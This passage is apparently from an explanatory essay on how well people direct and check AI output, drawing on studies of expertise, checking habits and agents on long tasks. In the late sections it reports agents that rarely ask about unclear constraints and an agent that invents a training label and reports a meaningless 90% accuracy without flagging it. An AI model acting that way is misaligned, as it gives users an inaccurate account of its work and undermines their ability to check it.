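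To measure either, one needs to know how the checker treats right outputs as well as wrong ones. A hit is a wrong output that the checker rejects, and a false alarm is a right output that the checker rejects. In the simplest version of the theory, every output gives the checker a stronger or weaker impression that something is off. Wrong outputs give stronger impressions on average, but the two groups overlap. The checker rejects whatever exceeds a certain strength, known as the criterion. Sensitivity, or *d*′, is the distance between the averages of the two groups, in standard deviations:

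*d*′ = *z*(hits) − *z*(false alarms).

In this formula *z* is not the test result from the shop. It converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The usual measure of the criterion is

*c* = −½ [*z*(hits) + *z*(false alarms)].

The measure of bias is zero for a checker that leans neither way, positive for one inclined to accept, and negative for one inclined to reject. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), a study of the Turing test, uses the same approach to measure *d*′, which is how well judges tell AI answers from human ones. A judge who always picked the first answer would often be right, but would have a *d*′ of zero.

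A hypothetical novice rejects 40% of wrong reports and 20% of sound ones, which gives a *d*′ of −0.25 − (−0.84), or about 0.59. A hypothetical expert rejects 70% of wrong reports and 10% of sound ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.81. The last two columns below are based on each of them checking 100 reports, 20 of which are wrong.

| Checker | Hits | False alarms | *d*′ | *c* | Wrong reports rejected | Sound reports rejected |
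|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 40% | 20% | 0.59 | 0.55 | 8 of 20 | 16 of 80 |
| Same novice, more suspicious | 60% | 37% | 0.59 | 0.04 | 12 of 20 | about 30 of 80 |
| Expert | 70% | 10% | 1.81 | 0.38 | 14 of 20 | 8 of 80 |

A novice who grows more suspicious without learning anything must reject about 37% of the sound reports to catch 60% of the wrong ones. That means rejecting about 14 more sound reports to catch four more wrong ones. The expert is also slightly readier to reject reports than the novice was at first, but this explains little of the difference between them. With the expert's criterion and no more knowledge, the novice would catch only 47% of the wrong reports, up from 40%.

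The share of correct verdicts would hide this. Someone who accepted every report would be right on 80 of the 100 without catching any errors, while the novice would be right on 72. So a company that scored its reviewers on accuracy alone could prefer those who don't check the reports.

These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the impressions follow normal curves with equal spread. Sensitivity also depends on the conditions of the task as well as on the checker. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people validated information that an AI system had extracted. One experiment varied what participants learned beforehand, the other varied how the information looked during the task, and both changes significantly affected how well people found errors. Langer and colleagues add that a study of unfair outputs has to choose a standard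 of fairness first. A standard is also needed wherever else people disagree about what a good answer is, because without one nobody can say which rejections are hits.

### Errors that leave nothing on the page

The inflated *z* is an error of commission, meaning that the output contains something wrong. If the reply also leaves out returned goods, that is an error of omission, meaning that something needed is missing. A patient reader who questions every claim in the reply would at least come across the *z*, but might not be reminded of returns.

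In his 1962 paper, Simon observed that descriptions can be short because they don't mention what is absent. Mother Hubbard, in the nursery rhyme, could report that her cupboard was bare without listing everything it might have held. But a reader who wants to know what is missing from a report needs that list, and for a data analysis that means knowing the range of possible solutions. Finding an omission therefore requires much of the same knowledge as writing a good request.

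People can't rely on checking the reply to make up for a careless prompt, because they may overlook the same thing both times. Suppose 30% of shop owners would fail to mention returns in the request and 30% would fail to notice their absence from the reply. If the two failures were unrelated, 9% of owners would miss the problem at both stages. But an owner who has never thought about returns will miss it both times, and if that is the only reason anyone fails, the full 30% will.

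An experiment with AI reviewers suggests that omissions are harder for AI models to catch too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and gave the papers to seven general-purpose models, five of them in two settings each, and to two commercial reviewing tools. The errors came from a list of 62 types, including faulty statistics, unsupported causal claims and conclusions that reached beyond the people studied. The models found nearly every error in the first set, so to make the test harder, Litvak had to delete text as well as insert mistakes. One deletion removed a statistical transformation needed in a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of other studies. Another removed the explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

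The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with its reasoning effort set high, caught 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91, and the commercial tools caught two more. All seven errors that every system missed were deletions. In one case, Litvak had removed the researchers' disclosures about preregistration (registering a plan before collecting data) and their statement that they had reported all their measures, manipulations and exclusions. Litvak remarks that a careful reviewer would ask about the missing information. Without it, readers can't tell whether the researchers tried many analyses and published the ones that worked.

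Pooling three runs of the same model turned up no further errors, but different models often missed different things. A user who wants a second opinion is therefore probably better off asking a different model, although this helps less when every model misses the same thing.

Litvak counted hits but not false alarms, so we can't calculate *d*′ for these systems. The better systems generally made more comments (512 from GPT-5.5 with high reasoning, 125 from the weakest tool), so some of their advantage could come from objecting more readily. Litvak also used a language model to match comments to the planted errors and checked only some of the matches by hand. The paper doesn't give the number of deletions among the 100 errors, so we can't use the seven misses to calculate how often deletions were missed, but they do show which errors no system caught.

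The test involved no human reviewers, who might be better or worse at finding deletions. Visani Scozzi and colleagues saw a few people notice that something was missing. One participant had asked for papers on the use of storytelling in designing for health conditions. The first reply mentioned storytelling in its opening paragraph, and the participant realised that neither of the first two replies had suggested any storytelling papers only when they reread the conversation after the second. Another participant, who was working from a paper's list of deceptive practices, saw that the model had merged two items into one. Both could compare the output with something they already had, either their own request or the original list. The shop's owner can't check an analysis this way unless they already know what it should contain or somebody else tells them. These two incidents can't establish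 how often people miss omissions.

### How people check in practice

For *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the United States in May 2025, and 70% thought AI systems make mistakes at least sometimes. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer to an open question about checking, 75% reported checking at least some of the time and 24% rarely or never. A quarter mentioned comparing the output with other sources, mostly through search engines and websites. Some who didn't check said that they used AI to save time and that checking would defeat the purpose.

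These are people's own accounts of their habits, and people may exaggerate how carefully they check. They may also leave out checking they do in their heads. One respondent looked things up unless they knew the subject well enough to judge the answer themselves. An expert who compares a reply with what they already know has checked it without looking anything up, so counting how often people look things up would underestimate how much experts check.

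About 11% of respondents said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd or contradicts what they already know. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may skip checking when the output contains only errors they can't easily spot. Suppose each of the invented checkers investigates every report they would have rejected, and investigation always gives the right verdict. They then no longer reject any sound reports, so suspicion is more useful than before. But they still miss the errors that never looked suspicious, however carefully they investigate. The first novice investigates 24 reports and catches 8 of the 20 wrong ones, the suspicious novice investigates about 42 and catches 12, and the expert investigates 22 and catches 14.

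Telling people to be careful can lead them to investigate more often, but it doesn't teach them where to look. Respondents disliked general reminders that AI makes mistakes and preferred advice to check the results. Some also wanted to know how to check them quickly.

In the think-aloud study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, the 16 academics' knowledge affected whether they checked the model's output. When they asked for a summary of a paper they knew, they checked the points that clashed with their memory of it. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, although they were least able to judge those by reading them. The participants were eleven doctoral students and five postdoctoral researchers, all used to evaluating sources, but ten had worked on their topic for a year or less, so they were not necessarily experts in the task. The researchers did not tell them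 beforehand that the study was about checking.

Recognizing their own ignorance sometimes led participants to check the model's output. One who was new to evaluating participatory research admitted to not knowing what they were doing and looked for the model's sources. But the same person later accepted "participatory impact", a term they had never heard of, as useful. Familiarity with a concept, which usually helped participants check the model, could also lead them to postpone checking. When a model suggested intersectionality to a participant who knew the concept and its originator, Kimberlé Crenshaw, the participant adopted the idea and left further checking for later.

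Success also made people less careful. One researcher checked a quotation, found its two halves in separate sentences of the paper, and didn't check the next two quotations. Six participants noticed inaccuracies and let them pass. In one case the model had written GPT-4 where the paper meant GPT-4V, a version that also handles images, and the reader decided the error didn't matter for the task. That may have been good judgement, since a person who understands the task can tell which errors matter. The same reader and five other participants planned to check information only when they used it in their own work. Visani Scozzi and colleagues worry that new researchers may never reach that point.

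Checking also sometimes failed when people decided to do it. One participant asked three times for sources and received invented references in a convincing academic format. Another, who was looking for individual studies, rejected a paper because a research tool had wrongly labelled it a systematic review. In signal detection theory, this error is a false alarm, and the participant lost a source they might have used.

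The study was small. Participants mostly used models from the GPT-4o generation, so the particular mistakes may be less common now. Thinking aloud also captures only decisions people are aware of making, and the researchers note that they could not see most quick decisions not to check.

Data analysts can inspect more than the readers of a summary, because they can see the data and often the code. Gu, Shang and colleagues studied them in *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?* (2024). According to Kelley and colleagues' summary of that work, analysts typically used procedural strategies, which concern the steps of the analysis, and data-oriented ones, which concern the data. If the shop's owner tried both, following the steps would show that the model's test treats all 10,000 rows as separate observations, and looking at the file would show that each customer number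 appears ten times. An owner who doesn't know that these two facts conflict could see both and still accept the result.

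## How much domain knowledge is enough, and what can stand in for it

To question the shop's inflated *z*, the owner needs to know only that an analysis should count whatever the shop randomised, which here means customers. Most of what a statistician knows beyond that would not help with this report. A little domain knowledge may therefore bring most of the benefit of a lot. Familiarity with AI might also make up for some gaps in domain knowledge, as might training in the trade that usually does the work, such as programming.

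### Knowing the subject and knowing the trade

Claude Code is an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs code at a user's request. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and rated the user's expertise at the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. The rating depended on how precisely users framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they tended to correct Claude or the other way round.

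The ratings measure expertise in the task rather than job title, so an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if they tell Claude exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce and then notice the case it gets wrong at the end of the month.

The model also judged whether users achieved their goals. A session counts as a verified success if the model judged it successful and the transcript contains at least one piece of hard evidence, such as passing tests, saved changes that match the task, or the user's explicit confirmation. A session counts as having hit trouble if the transcript contains similar evidence of failure, such as errors or a frustrated user. The rates below are adjusted for differences in the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject, and whether the user works in software.

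| Outcome | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, all sessions | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success, all sessions | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success after hitting trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| At least partial success after hitting trouble | 60% | 80–81% (intermediate and above) |
| Gave up without any code after hitting trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

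Most of the improvement comes between the novice and intermediate levels. Anthropic concludes that a working knowledge of the subject brings most of the benefit and deep specialisation adds only a little more.

Working in software made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else. For at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%. Managers reached verified success slightly more often than software workers, perhaps because they are used to delegating or because they are more likely to tell Claude that they got what they wanted, which counts as evidence of success.

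Experts also got more work out of each prompt. A typical expert prompt led to 12 actions, such as reading a file or running a command, compared with five for a typical novice prompt. But experts and novices bring different work to Claude. After adjusting for that, the user's occupation and the version of Claude, Anthropic estimates that each step up the expertise scale adds 9% more actions. Over four steps, that compounds to about 1.4 times as many actions (1.09⁴), compared with 2.4 times in the unadjusted figures. Most of the raw difference therefore reflects what people were doing and which model they used, rather than their expertise.

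### Two ratings from one transcript

The study has a serious weakness: its ratings of expertise and success come from the same transcript. If a user asks Claude to run some tests and they pass, the request makes the user look more expert, and the passing tests are hard evidence of success. If a user corrects a mistake and the code then works, both ratings rise. A competent user whose session goes badly for reasons unrelated to their expertise may also come across as confused. Some of the link between expertise and verified success could therefore come from how Anthropic measured them.

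The "at least partial success" measure doesn't require hard evidence, so this problem affects it less. Novices still trail by about 14 percentage points on it. The difference could have other causes, because users' knowledge wasn't randomly assigned. Those who know more about a task may also think faster or have more practice with Claude.

The measure of success can also understate the advantage of expertise. If the shop's owner accepts the *z* of 2.6 and thanks the model, the session could count as a verified success. An expert who objects to the sample size adds a sign of failure to the transcript, even though the shop is better off. The small difference between intermediate users and experts may therefore partly reflect errors that neither the intermediate users nor the model rating their sessions detected. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't observe what happened after a session, including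 whether anybody used the code.

### Knowing the tool

In a report on how people learn to use Claude, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users. In conversations from February 2026, the longer-standing users succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, again as judged by Claude. The difference was about 3 points when comparing conversations within the same narrow type of task, such as valuing a company, and about 4 points after also controlling for the model, the country and the type of use.

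Practice may explain the 4-point gap between newer and longer-term users, but people who found Claude useless had probably stopped using it, and early adopters may have been unusually skilled from the start. They may also have known more about their subjects, which the report doesn't measure. The 14-point gap for subject knowledge doesn't show that knowledge matters three times as much as practice, because the two studies define success differently. The first also compares opposite parts of a five-point scale, while the second only splits users at six months.

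*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence about practice. The researchers asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture by writing prompts for DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. Participants could see the target picture throughout and had 25 minutes to make at least ten attempts. The researchers randomly gave some of them DALL-E 2 and others the newer DALL-E 3, without saying which, and used a program to score how closely each image matched the target.

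DALL-E 3 users scored 0.0164 higher than DALL-E 2 users, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The researchers also ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, where they scored 0.0084 higher, accounting for 51% of the improvement. The other 49% came from differences between the two groups' prompts. DALL-E 3 users wrote prompts that were 24% longer and more descriptive, and they built more on their earlier attempts. Their prompts did not reliably score higher on DALL-E 2, so the extra detail helped only when the model could use it.

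People therefore learned to use a better model within 25 minutes, without any training. But the target picture showed them exactly what a good answer looked like, which users of language models often don't know. They could compare every attempt with the picture, so they had no intentionality gap to cross. The experiment shows how much familiarity with a tool can add once people know what they want.

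A third group used DALL-E 3 while GPT-4, a language model, secretly rewrote their prompts. The rewriting removed 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage over the older model, because GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or changed the meaning. The rewriting was meant to improve images in general, but these users wanted to match one particular picture.

Some researchers go further and argue that skill with AI matters more than knowledge of the subject. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, recruited 179 students, mostly engineers, to spend three days learning how language models work. They randomly assigned some to study with ChatGPT and the others to use anything except language models. The ChatGPT group averaged 56% on the final exam and the others 48%. What the researchers call AI interaction competence predicted who gained more from ChatGPT, but university grades and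 earlier knowledge of the subject did not reliably predict this.

This result weakens the case for domain knowledge less than it seems to. AI interaction competence includes checking a model's output for accuracy, which depends partly on knowing the subject. The subject here was language models, so a student who knew how to use one already knew something about the subject. The paper is also inconsistent about how the researchers measured this competence. It lists the skill among those students rated in themselves beforehand, but later says that the researchers inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to rate it. The lack of a statistically significant result for earlier knowledge also doesn't show that it had no effect. In an exploratory analysis, students who began with very little knowledge seemed to gain no clear advantage from ChatGPT, and the researchers suggest that these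 students may not have known what to ask.

Anand and Idan also gave some of the novices a map of the essential topics and an order for studying them. These students averaged 45%, and novices who used ChatGPT without the map averaged 38%. The evidence is weak, since a difference this large could arise by chance more than 5% of the time, but the map seemed to help the students least skilled with AI the most. A beginner can use a list of topics to see what to ask about, so the list may stand in for a small part of what an expert knows.

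### Outsiders at a trading firm

A stronger test of domain knowledge is to have people with different backgrounds do the same task. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) did this with 78 employees of IG Group, a British online trading company. Twelve were web analysts, who regularly write investing articles for the company's website. Another 26 were marketing specialists, who had not written such articles but roughly understood the analysts' work. The other 40 were technologists, such as software developers and data scientists, with no background in marketing or writing.

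Everyone had to outline an article and then write it, and the researchers randomly decided who could use an AI tool built for the purpose. Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Group | Outline without AI | Outline with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
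| Technologists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, all three groups produced outlines of about the same quality, and the marketers' articles were about as good as the analysts'. The technologists' articles were worse. Technologists who wrote without AI averaged 3.42, so the tool hardly changed their scores. *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026) instead gives 3.42 as their score with AI. By either account, technologists using AI scored about half a point below the other groups.

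The researchers attribute this to knowledge distance, the gap between a person's expertise and what the task needs. A clarinettist, for example, can take up the saxophone more easily than the violin. The researchers learned in interviews that many technologists had copied the tool's suggestions into their articles because they couldn't tell which wording to keep. Olga Pirog, then IG's head of data and AI, told Harvard Business Review that the marketers knew what good content looked like but had no experience of writing it. So they knew the solution space well enough to judge a draft, and the tool could write it for them.

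This is the clearest evidence that a person may need less knowledge to direct and check a piece of work than to produce it, but the experiment was very small. If half of the 12 analysts had the tool, their average of 3.96 comes from six people, far too few to show that the marketers were really their equals. The researchers assigned the tool at random but couldn't assign occupations, so the technologists may also have cared less about an investing article or been weaker writers to begin with.

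### When the model knows more than its user

A model's knowledge might make up for what a person lacks. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues) tested this with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios written by doctors and imagined being the patient. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student develops a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and listed the conditions they had considered.

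The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. Participants using the same models did so in less than 34.5% and less than 44.2% of cases, respectively. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

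The conversations show where the models' knowledge was lost. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of them, depending on the model, or about 69% on average. So roughly 26 percentage points were lost before the model mentioned a relevant condition, and at least another 34 between that mention and the participant's answer.

The first loss occurred partly because participants directed the model poorly. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later. Some people asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited the model's replies. The participants had the full scenario in front of them and could have copied it out, so they probably didn't know which details mattered or didn't take the trouble to include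 them. A worried patient might try harder than these participants, who weren't ill and earned £2.25.

The models were also at fault. When two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss came from poor checking. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. If they had picked from the models' suggestions at random, about 34% of their picks would have been relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at telling good suggestions from bad ones.

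Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models, which played the patient and consulted the same assistants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did. Their medical knowledge may have helped them decide what to tell the assistants and which of their suggestions to accept, but they were probably also more thorough than paid volunteers.

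The researchers collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now old. Newer models would probably do even better on the scenarios alone, but Bean and colleagues think it is unclear whether people using them would too. Follow-up questions from the model about missing symptoms, like those a doctor asks, could reduce the first loss. The second might shrink if the model gave one clear recommendation instead of several possibilities, but the patient would then have less information to work with when the recommendation is wrong.

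### Levelling up or pulling ahead

Researchers disagree about whether AI narrows or widens the gap between weaker and stronger workers. Sumability's *Generative AI Boosts Productivity but Requires Careful Implementation to Complement Humans*, a short research summary, reports that AI tools made contact-centre agents 14% more productive and that AI especially helps less experienced workers. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026), an experiment with management consultants, likewise found that weaker performers gained most on tasks the model could do. In the Claude Code study, however, experts succeeded more often, which seems to point the other way.

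Part of the disagreement comes from comparing gains with final results, because experts can do best with AI even where novices gain most from it. When the IG employees outlined an article, the tool raised the technologists' average score by 1.03 points, the marketers' by 1.14 and the analysts' by only 0.30. The outsiders gained most, but no group finished far ahead. Anthropic studied only sessions with Claude Code, so it can compare final results but not gains. A novice who could never have written a script alone gains something even if the agent succeeds only one time in seven, while an expert who could have written it in an hour may gain little even when the agent succeeds.

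Jahani and colleagues give a simple mathematical account of why better models might narrow the gap. Let θ be the model's capability, *s* the user's skill at prompting and *x* the effort the user puts in. The quality of the result is

*Q* = 1 − e^(−θ*sx*),

so that more effort always helps, but by less and less, and quality never exceeds 1. If each unit of effort costs *k*, the user stops when another unit would add less than it costs. At that point the quality is

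*Q* = 1 − *k*/(θ*s*).

Suppose *k* is 0.05, a weak user has a skill of 0.25, and a strong user has a skill of 0.5. With a model of capability 0.5, the weak user reaches 0.6 and the strong user 0.8. With a model of capability 1, they reach 0.8 and 0.9. The better model helps both, but it halves the gap between them because the strong user was already closer to the maximum.

In the DALL-E experiment, weaker performers gained more from the newer model, as the equation implied. The equation also implied that stronger users would benefit more from changing their prompts, but the researchers found no sign of that.

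The equation assumes that quality has a ceiling and that a more capable model can always make up for a less skilled user. Both assumptions hold for copying a picture but may not hold for other tasks. The second fails when the model needs a fact that only the user can supply, as it may with the shop's returns. Better models could then widen the gap between users, because the owner who mentions returns benefits from every other improvement in the analysis, while the owner who doesn't still gets the wrong total.

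### Experts who worked more slowly

The best-known evidence against the value of AI to experts comes from METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems. In early 2025, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

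These developers knew their projects extremely well, and the AI tools did not. They could often have made a change themselves in the time it took to explain it to a model and correct the result. That is a plausible explanation for the slowdown, but the trial can't confirm it, because METR had no group of newcomers working on the same projects. We therefore don't know whether AI would have helped novices more or slowed them down even further.

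METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers now took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR thinks the true savings were probably larger. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, even for $50 an hour, and some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the trial missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Some developers also worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

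The 2025 slowdown therefore applies to experts using the tools of that time and doesn't show that expertise slows people down in general. METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, which prevents people from holding back the tasks that suit AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those using Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two models, so it can't show how much time either saves over working without AI, or whether experts gain more than novices.

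### Task, time and the assistant's own knowledge

The type of task matters. At IG, the technologists matched the analysts on outlines but not on articles, so their background alone can't explain why they fell behind. Vendraminelli and colleagues conclude that AI is better at closing gaps in conceiving work than in carrying it out. That distinction doesn't apply well to software. In a typical Claude Code session, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. The agent therefore did most of the carrying out, and people from every large occupation still did nearly as well as programmers.

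How easily the user can judge the result may explain both findings better. People can run a program and see whether it works, at least on the cases they try. According to Harvard Business Review, when the IG employees outlined an article, they only had to understand whether a proposed topic was good enough. A full article can't be tested the way a program can, and readers who don't know what good financial writing looks like can't judge it themselves. This is an inference from two very different studies, but it also fits the DALL-E experiment, where everyone could compare their image with the target and even the weakest performers improved.

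Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. Rand reports that IG employees using AI spent an average of 22 minutes writing, while those without it spent 87. If the technologists were near that average, they stopped long before their unaided colleagues did. Anand and Idan asked one group of novices to study for four hours a day instead of three, and that group averaged 37% in the exam, compared with 38% for the others. Extra attempts helped in the DALL-E experiment because people could see whether each one had brought them closer to their goal, but more time is of little use to someone who can't tell a better draft from a worse one.

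A third possibility is that AI helps novices most when the assistant has the knowledge that experts would bring. Contact centres fit this explanation because many customers have the same problems, and an assistant that reads a customer's message can suggest the kind of reply an experienced agent would give. But the medical experiment shows that the assistant's knowledge isn't enough. The models could nearly always identify a relevant condition, yet people still failed to obtain it from them or to recognise it. The medical models had only what participants thought to tell them, whereas the contact-centre assistant works from the customer's own message.

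How much domain knowledge a user needs therefore depends on what the model lacks and what the user would have to notice. IG's marketers knew enough to judge an article without having written one. The shop's owner could know enough without being able to program or calculate a standard error, provided they know about the returns and the right unit to count.

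## Directing and reviewing agents on long tasks

Someone who asks a language model for one number can check it before asking for anything else. An agent writing a whole sales report makes and acts on one choice after another, and its user may see nothing until the report is finished. The user still has to direct and check the work but has fewer chances to do either.

### Many choices between two instructions

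Suppose an agent makes 20 choices that its user left open, and each choice has a 95% chance of suiting the user. If the choices are independent, the probability that all 20 suit the user is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. With 50 choices, it is about 8%. Real choices are linked and many hardly matter, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly small risks add up.

Later steps also depend on earlier ones. Suppose the shop's records list each return as a sale with a negative price, and the agent deletes the negative prices as typing errors. It then ranks the products, finds that shoes sell best and recommends advertising them more, although customers return most of them. The report's totals match each other and the cleaned file, so an owner who repeats the arithmetic finds nothing wrong. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes such results as "internally consistent yet fundamentally wrong".

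*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports on 1,122 runs in which an agent made at least one mistake. Reasoning and planning accounted for 46% of first mistakes and 35% of all mistakes, while faulty actions accounted for 24% and 45%, respectively. Many of the faults a reviewer can see therefore result from an earlier decision. In about 70% of the runs, the agent never recovered well enough to solve the task. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports more hopeful figures from 50 failed runs, in which agents later repaired 62% of their errors and 31% lasted to the end, though this count leaves out the one critical error in each run.

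An agent could stop and ask about the choices its user left open, but *AM-Bench* (2026) reports that agents rarely ask for clarification when users leave constraints unclear, such as which data the agent may open. How often they ask varies greatly between models. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), which tested agents on vague instructions for managing computer systems, Anthropic's Haiku asked the user in up to 44.5% of runs and DeepSeek-v4 in 1.7%.

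This is seldom obvious from the finished work. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) give the example of an agent that drops incomplete records, which changes the population an analysis describes. That choice may be reasonable, but the evidence of it is scattered across messages, tool results and intermediate files. Users may not look for it, either. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), some people building a website with an agent felt no desire to review its changes because they could preview the site.

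### A model that predicts its own invention

In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) watched 20 professionals direct an agent through a task with a hidden trap of this kind. The participants were data scientists, designers, product managers and software engineers, five of each, at one large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave, using GitHub Copilot as an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6. They had to deliver a notebook, a document that combines code, its output and explanations. The task came from a real hiring test for data scientists, which gave applicants several days to work without AI.

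The data described employees' working habits but did not record who had left. The written instructions mentioned this and made dealing with it part of the task. When the researchers simply gave those instructions to the agent, it fell into a mistake called label leakage. The label is the thing a model learns to predict, which here is whether someone left. With invented details, the mistake goes like this:

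1. The agent finds no label, so it makes one. It adds up each person's evening work, meeting hours and so on into a risk score, and marks the 15% with the highest scores as having left.
2. It trains a model to predict this label from the employees' data, including the same columns that it has just added up.
3. It tests the model on employees it had set aside. Their labels came from the same sum, so a model that has rediscovered the sum gets nearly all of them right.
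4. The notebook reports an accuracy of 90% or more.

The accuracy is meaningless because the calculation used no information about who left. If the agent had marked the people with the *lowest* scores instead, the model would have learned that rule equally well. Removing the risk score from the data doesn't help if the variables used to compute it remain, and neither does testing the model on employees held out of training, though that is normally good practice.

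A better notebook would explain that the label is simulated, so the results are not evidence about real departures. It could also keep the label separate from the inputs, for example by using earlier weeks to predict a label based on later ones. A user can see the need for these changes just by asking where the label came from.

### What experts and novices produced

Ma and colleagues measured expertise with 28 survey questions about experience, habits and confidence in data science. Eight participants counted as experts: all five data scientists, two product managers and a software engineer. The graders scored each notebook on whether it contained the required parts (completeness) and whether its reasoning was sound (validity). Afterwards, the researchers asked participants about the missing label, how they had replaced it, which model and inputs they had used, and whether there was leakage.

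| Result | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Ran the whole analysis and showed example outputs | 2 of 8 | 6 of 12 |
| Average validity | 59% | 50% |
| Average understanding | 51% | 22% |
| Could explain the model's inputs | 4 of 7 | 1 of 10 |
| Built a model with leakage and didn't notice | 4 of 6 | 7 of 9 |

Novices' notebooks were on average 14.6 percentage points more complete than experts'. The experts' notebooks were slightly more valid and slightly less likely to contain leakage, though the leakage rates would have been equal if one fewer novice had made the mistake. Of the 15 notebooks with a model, 11 contained leakage, and none of the people who submitted them had noticed. Only two participants, both data scientists, noticed leakage or deliberately avoided it.

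Experts differed more clearly from novices in how well they understood their own work, though three of the eight experts scored zero. The other five must have averaged about 80%, while no novice scored above 60%. Expertise helps little if the person doesn't review the work. One of the experts who scored zero, a senior data scientist, had handed the work to several subagents, ignored their intermediate reasoning and run out of time before reviewing the result. Three experts and five novices couldn't say whether the original data recorded who had left, although they had read that it didn't.

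### Finishing or understanding

Participants' ways of working explain more of the results than their expertise alone. Ma and colleagues grouped them by how they began:

| How they planned | People | Experts among them | Completeness | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted the task into the prompt | 9 | 3 | 82% | 51% |
| Asked the agent questions | 6 | 1 | 38% | 50% |
| Explored the data and divided up the task | 5 | 4 | 18% | 65% |

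People who divided up the task usually then steered the agent's method and criticised its output. One product manager with a lot of data experience wanted to plot the data before relying on the agent's description of it. Most people who pasted in the task let the agent choose the method and skimmed the notebook at the end. All four people who gave the agent critical guidance during review were experts, and their notebooks were on average only 16% complete.

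The more a participant led the work, the better they understood it (a rank correlation of 0.73) and the less they finished (−0.59). One data scientist answered every question about the work correctly but completed only an eighth of the notebook. A designer who sent only two prompts completed everything and scored zero on understanding. Another designer spent the session asking about concepts, completed nothing and afterwards could answer only the question about the missing label. Half an hour of asking questions didn't give this novice the knowledge the data scientist already had.

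The time limit probably explains much of this trade-off. With the several days that job applicants get, the careful participants could have finished, and the quick ones could have reviewed their notebooks. Ma and colleagues also didn't assign people to a way of working, so those who led the work may have understood more from the start. The careful group's higher validity scores are hard to interpret because the graders skipped criteria for stages that a notebook never reached, which gave unfinished notebooks fewer chances to go wrong.

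Participants who trusted AI more before the session were more confident in their results afterwards, but the graders did not score their notebooks higher. Novices tended to work less closely with the agent than they had said they usually would, by about one step on a five-step scale, whereas experts on average worked about as closely as they had said.

### Asking the agent to check itself

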